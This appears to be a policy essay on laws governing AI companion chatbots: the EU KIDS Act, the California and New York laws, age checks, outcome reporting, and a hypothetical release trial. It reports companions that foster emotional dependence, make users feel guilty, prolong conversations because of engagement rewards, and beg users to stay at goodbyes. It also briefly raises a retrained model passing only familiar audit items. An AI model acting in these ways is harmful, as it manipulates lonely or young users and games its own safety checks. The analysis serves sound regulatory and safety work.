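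The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would require companies to avoid features that simulate relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would apply to general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated companions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

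Roeingh doubts that companies can predict when attachment will become dependence. Companies could at least look for dependence after launch by asking whether users have tried and failed to cut down, and whether they see less of other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, so a company would have to study them separately.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* tries to trace such problems to their causes, which is more useful to a designer than a list of forbidden phrases. For example, a companion may seem anxious about being left because its training text contained anxious lovers, because the company rewarded long conversations, or because designers wanted a believable character. Filtering out the clingy replies would not change the reward for long conversations, and the companion's replies might still prolong them in other ways. Roeingh points out that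 the EU proposal doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models. A developer could reduce the problem by training on what users think of a conversation a week later, as well as on their ratings at the time.

Some companions also make users feel protective of them. One Replika user quoted in the paper had stopped talking to his companion while he worried about what would happen to her if he could no longer come back. A companion could tell such a user plainly that it doesn't wait for him or suffer between chats. The paper also suggests giving some relationships a happy ending, and cites the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset their owners, but some well-kept ones found a partner and moved away. Nobody has tested whether such an ending would help an adult who is attached to a companion.

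Another remedy depends on the difference between what a user wants now and what he wants to want. The paper compares a companion designed only to satisfy present wants to a cigarette offered to someone who craves one but hopes to quit. A companion could let its user choose a bedtime in the morning and hold to it when he asks for ten more minutes at midnight, so the only restriction is one he chose himself.

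Under the paper's standard, a companion is harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A companion could therefore make someone happier than she would be without it and still harm her, because the same company could have comforted her without making her feel guilty. The standard is demanding but reasonable when the company can afford the better design. Proving such harm would require a trial comparing the two designs.

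### Age limits and age checks

Lawmakers have focused on children, although the main trials of companions enrolled adults. The case for protecting children therefore rests largely on serious incidents, surveys, and the expectation that young people are more easily influenced. These may justify caution, but they can't show which limits would help.

Children confide in these systems, often without their parents' knowledge. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French children and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used a general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used AI, 14% confided in it. Adam's Law limits children by default to an hour per session and two hours a day but lets parents change the limits, which is a weakness because parents who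 don't know about the app can't make a sensible choice.

An age limit also has to cover the products that children use. In June 2026, the British government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) objects that most teenagers who want company turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant rather than a partner.

Companies also need to find out how old their users are. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California will rely mostly on an age signal from the user's phone or computer. For people who use a web browser, the state's draft rules allow companies to estimate age from a face, check an identity document, or use a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether someone is a minor. The rules don't allow companies to rely on users to state their own age.

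Even a good age check will misclassify many people. Suppose a service has a million users, including 100,000 minors, and its check is right 95% of the time for both groups. It will treat 5,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors. New York's law makes these mistakes worse for adults, because a company must give everyone the restricted version until it has established that they are 18 or over. Until the state issues detailed rules, companies must offer at least one check that doesn't require a government identity document or that keeps the user anonymous. Some adults who use a companion for private conversations will still refuse to be checked and lose the version they liked.

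California lets companies skip age checks if they apply the children's protections to everyone. Skipping the checks protects privacy, but an isolated adult would then have a companion that remembered nothing by default and stopped after two hours a day.

Sudden restrictions can do harm too. Claypool wants companies to keep companions away from minors, but urges lawmakers to let them phase out existing use slowly, because abrupt changes have set off crises in attached users. New York's law takes effect just over nine weeks after the governor signed it. In China, the makers of three major AI services, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced that they would suspend customisable characters, including romantic companions. A rule about dependence can therefore cause people to lose companions that the rule allowed.

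### Do the laws require anyone to measure outcomes?

| Law or proposal | Date | Closest duty to measuring outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | From July 2027, report the number of crisis referrals each year |
| California's Adam's Law | Most duties start in July 2027 | Assess risks to children before release, and later submit to audits |
| New York's S9051B | Takes effect in January 2027 | None |
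| China's rules | Introduced in July 2026 | Detect signs of distress and dependence |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Assess risks before launch and monitor them afterwards |

None of these duties depends on a measured change in users' loneliness, mood or time with other people. The EU's monitoring duty could later include such measurements, but small companies would be exempt from it.

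SB 243 comes close in one respect, because it requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". But the yearly report may contain only the number of crisis referrals and a description of the company's procedures, so the public won't see what those methods found. The number of referrals is hard to interpret by itself. If a company made 40,000 referrals among a million users one year and 60,000 among two million the next, the total would rise by half while the rate fell from 4 to 3 per 100 users. The lower rate could mean that fewer users were distressed, or that the detector missed more of those who were. Twenty referrals could also all have gone to one person. The report would be more useful if it included the number of users, the number of different people referred, and the share who went on to contact a service.

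Adam's Law requires companies to summarise any evaluation they have made of each serious harm, and to explain why if they used only public benchmarks. A company could comply by testing the chatbot's replies without asking any children how they are. The law also requires tests with children and parents, but only of whether they can find and use the safety features. It covers psychological harm only if it is severe, so it may not cover a child who gradually sees less of her friends.

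The law's independent audits could reveal more, because auditors must describe how the company tested its safeguards. The first audits are due by 2029, and later ones every two years. But companies will publish only a high-level summary, and those with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Claypool cites a forecast that all companion apps together would earn a little over $120 million in 2025. So the audits will probably cover the makers of big general-purpose assistants but few of the dedicated companion apps.

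Adam's Law also appears to leave a gap in protections for minors. It removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors when it takes effect in January 2027, but most of the duties that replace them don't start until July.

A badly designed outcome rule could also do harm. If regulators punished companies whose users were lonelier than the general public, the easiest way to comply would be to turn lonely people away. A fairer rule would compare a companion's users with similar people who didn't have it.

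### What developers count

Developers have more data than anyone else, but most of what they publish is about conversations. Anthropic's figures on flattery, for example, describe Claude's replies. Claypool reports OpenAI's published estimates that, in a given week, 1.2 million users showed signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 1.2 million may have expressed suicidal thoughts, and 560,000 may have had symptoms of mania or psychosis.

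False alarms could account for much of these totals. Among about 800 million weekly users, a detector that wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 would produce 800,000 false alarms, two-thirds of the 1.2 million reported. Outsiders can't judge the estimate unless OpenAI publishes the detector's error rates.

Even an accurate count of attached users would not show whether they were worse off. The number could fall because users made other friends, or because the company made the model colder and drove them to another app. A developer can test whether a model encourages reliance by giving it messages from imaginary lonely users and scoring its replies. The test is quick enough to run before every release, but it measures the model's conduct, not users' dependence.

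OpenAI measured users' loneliness and time with other people in its four-week trial with MIT, so a developer can do it, but these measurements aren't made regularly. Claypool mentions a former OpenAI safety researcher's proposal for quarterly public reports on mental health. These reports would be most informative if they followed the same randomly chosen users each time, including those who had stopped using the product.

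### The case for restriction and the case for choice

Claypool argues that companions are a reckless experiment on the public. He writes that loneliness prompts people to seek company, so a product that soothes it may make them feel better but leave them more isolated. He accepts that some users benefit for a time but sees no evidence that the benefits last, and he doesn't trust companies that profit from users' attention to look for harm. He wants the law to treat companions as high-risk products, keep them away from children, and stop companies from claiming health benefits they haven't proved.

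Some of this has good support, notably from the French experiment in which AI conversations displaced human company. But Claypool also relies on the MIT trial's link between heavy use and loneliness, which is only a correlation. And evidence of lasting benefit is lacking partly because there have been few long trials, and these have not shown lasting harm either.

Public Citizen's model law would bar minors from human-like chatbots but exempt therapeutic ones that a licensed professional prescribes and monitors, if independent clinical trials have shown them to be safe and effective. The enacted laws have no such rule. Permission would thus depend on how a chatbot affects its users. Applying the same rule to every companion for adults would be too strict, since few things people do for pleasure could pass a clinical trial, but it suits a product that claims to treat loneliness.

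The first argument against restriction is that some people have few alternatives. 杨 describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who has talked to a smart speaker every day for two years. It never gets impatient when she forgets and asks again, and with her children busy, she feels "much more at ease" having it around. A blunt rule could take that comfort away from people like her, though one woman's story can't show that such devices help most older people.

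Adults also make many choices that researchers wouldn't recommend, and few people think the law should stop them from watching television alone every night. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says he wants to "treat adult users like adults". Claypool replies that this means treating them "like guinea pigs". Both have a point. Adults can reasonably accept a risk, but only if the company has looked for it and told them what it found.

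Business groups make a more practical objection. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, warns that New York's new law could restrict homework help and coding tools, and that its vague wording raises free-speech problems. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier draft, that the state should first give its 2025 law on companions time to work. That would be a good argument if anyone were measuring whether the 2025 law worked, but the notices and safeguards it requires don't show how users are doing.

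For adults, the evidence supports rules against manipulation and false claims to be human much more strongly than it supports a ban on AI companions. Those rules still let adults choose to use a companion. Stricter rules for children are easier to defend, provided they exempt safety information and don't suddenly cut off users who are attached to a companion.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a company has built a companion for adults and wants to know whether to release it. None of the laws above would require the following trial, but a careful company could afford it.

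The company invites 5,400 adults who want an AI companion and randomly selects half to get access at once. The other half wait a year and can use anything else in the meantime, including ChatGPT. This is the right comparison for a launch decision because the waiting group shows what people would do if the product didn't exist. If 60% of each group still answer surveys after a year, each will have about 1,620 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

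Before anyone gets access, the company writes down which results would make it change the product and gives the list to an outside auditor. This stops the company from moving the thresholds once it has sales to protect. The thresholds below are judgements, and another company could defend different ones.

| When | What to measure | What should trigger a change |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Replies to 3,000 goodbyes, to crisis scripts, and to the same quarrel described from each side; users' loneliness, time with people and planned use | Any manipulative farewell, any encouragement of self-harm, or taking both sides of the quarrel |
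| One month | Actual use against planned use, enjoyment, and attempts to cut down | More than 5% of users have tried to cut down and failed |
| Six months | Loneliness on an ordinary day and weekly hours with other people, in both groups | Users are clearly lonelier than the waiting group, or see people for at least an hour less a week, by more than chance would explain |
| Twelve months | The same, plus whether users would start again, including those who quit | The same. If there is no benefit, the company must also stop advertising one |

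Whenever a company receives a credible report that its companion encouraged someone to hurt themselves, the company should read the conversation and fix the fault at once, without waiting for statistics.

In the first audit, the companion begs the user to stay after 9 of the 3,000 goodbyes (0.3%). The company had decided to accept none, so it retrains the model and repeats the audit with newly written goodbyes, in case the model has learned to pass only the old ones. The companion never begs in the second audit, so the true rate is probably below 0.1%, and the trial begins.

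After a month, 3% of users have tried to cut down and failed. This is under the threshold, but the company adds a daily limit that users can set.

At six months, users are 0.04 standard deviations less lonely than the waiting group, with a plausible range from 0.11 less lonely to 0.03 lonelier. They also spend 1.2 fewer hours a week with other people than the waiting group does. If weekly hours vary between people with a standard deviation of 10, the plausible range for that drop is 0.5 to 1.9 hours. The drop passes the one-hour threshold and is too large to attribute to chance, so the company has to change something, even though its marketing team would like to announce that the companion doesn't make people lonely.

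The company suspects the evening notifications, which arrive when people might otherwise go out. It tells users about the coming change, then switches the notifications off for a random half and has the companion ask that half once a day about their plans with other people. At twelve months, these users spend 1.3 hours a week more with others than those who kept the old version (plausible range 0.3 to 2.3), and they are no lonelier. The company then gives everyone the new version and opens the app to the public.

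If the change had made no difference, the decision would have been harder. Adults may prefer an evening with a companion to an evening out, and some users would otherwise have spent that time with people they were glad to avoid. The company should have shown users their own hours and asked whether they would choose to start using the app again. If nearly all said yes, it could reasonably have released the app with the lost hours stated on the sign-up page. If many said no, it should have kept the app closed to new users, even if many current users were still paying.
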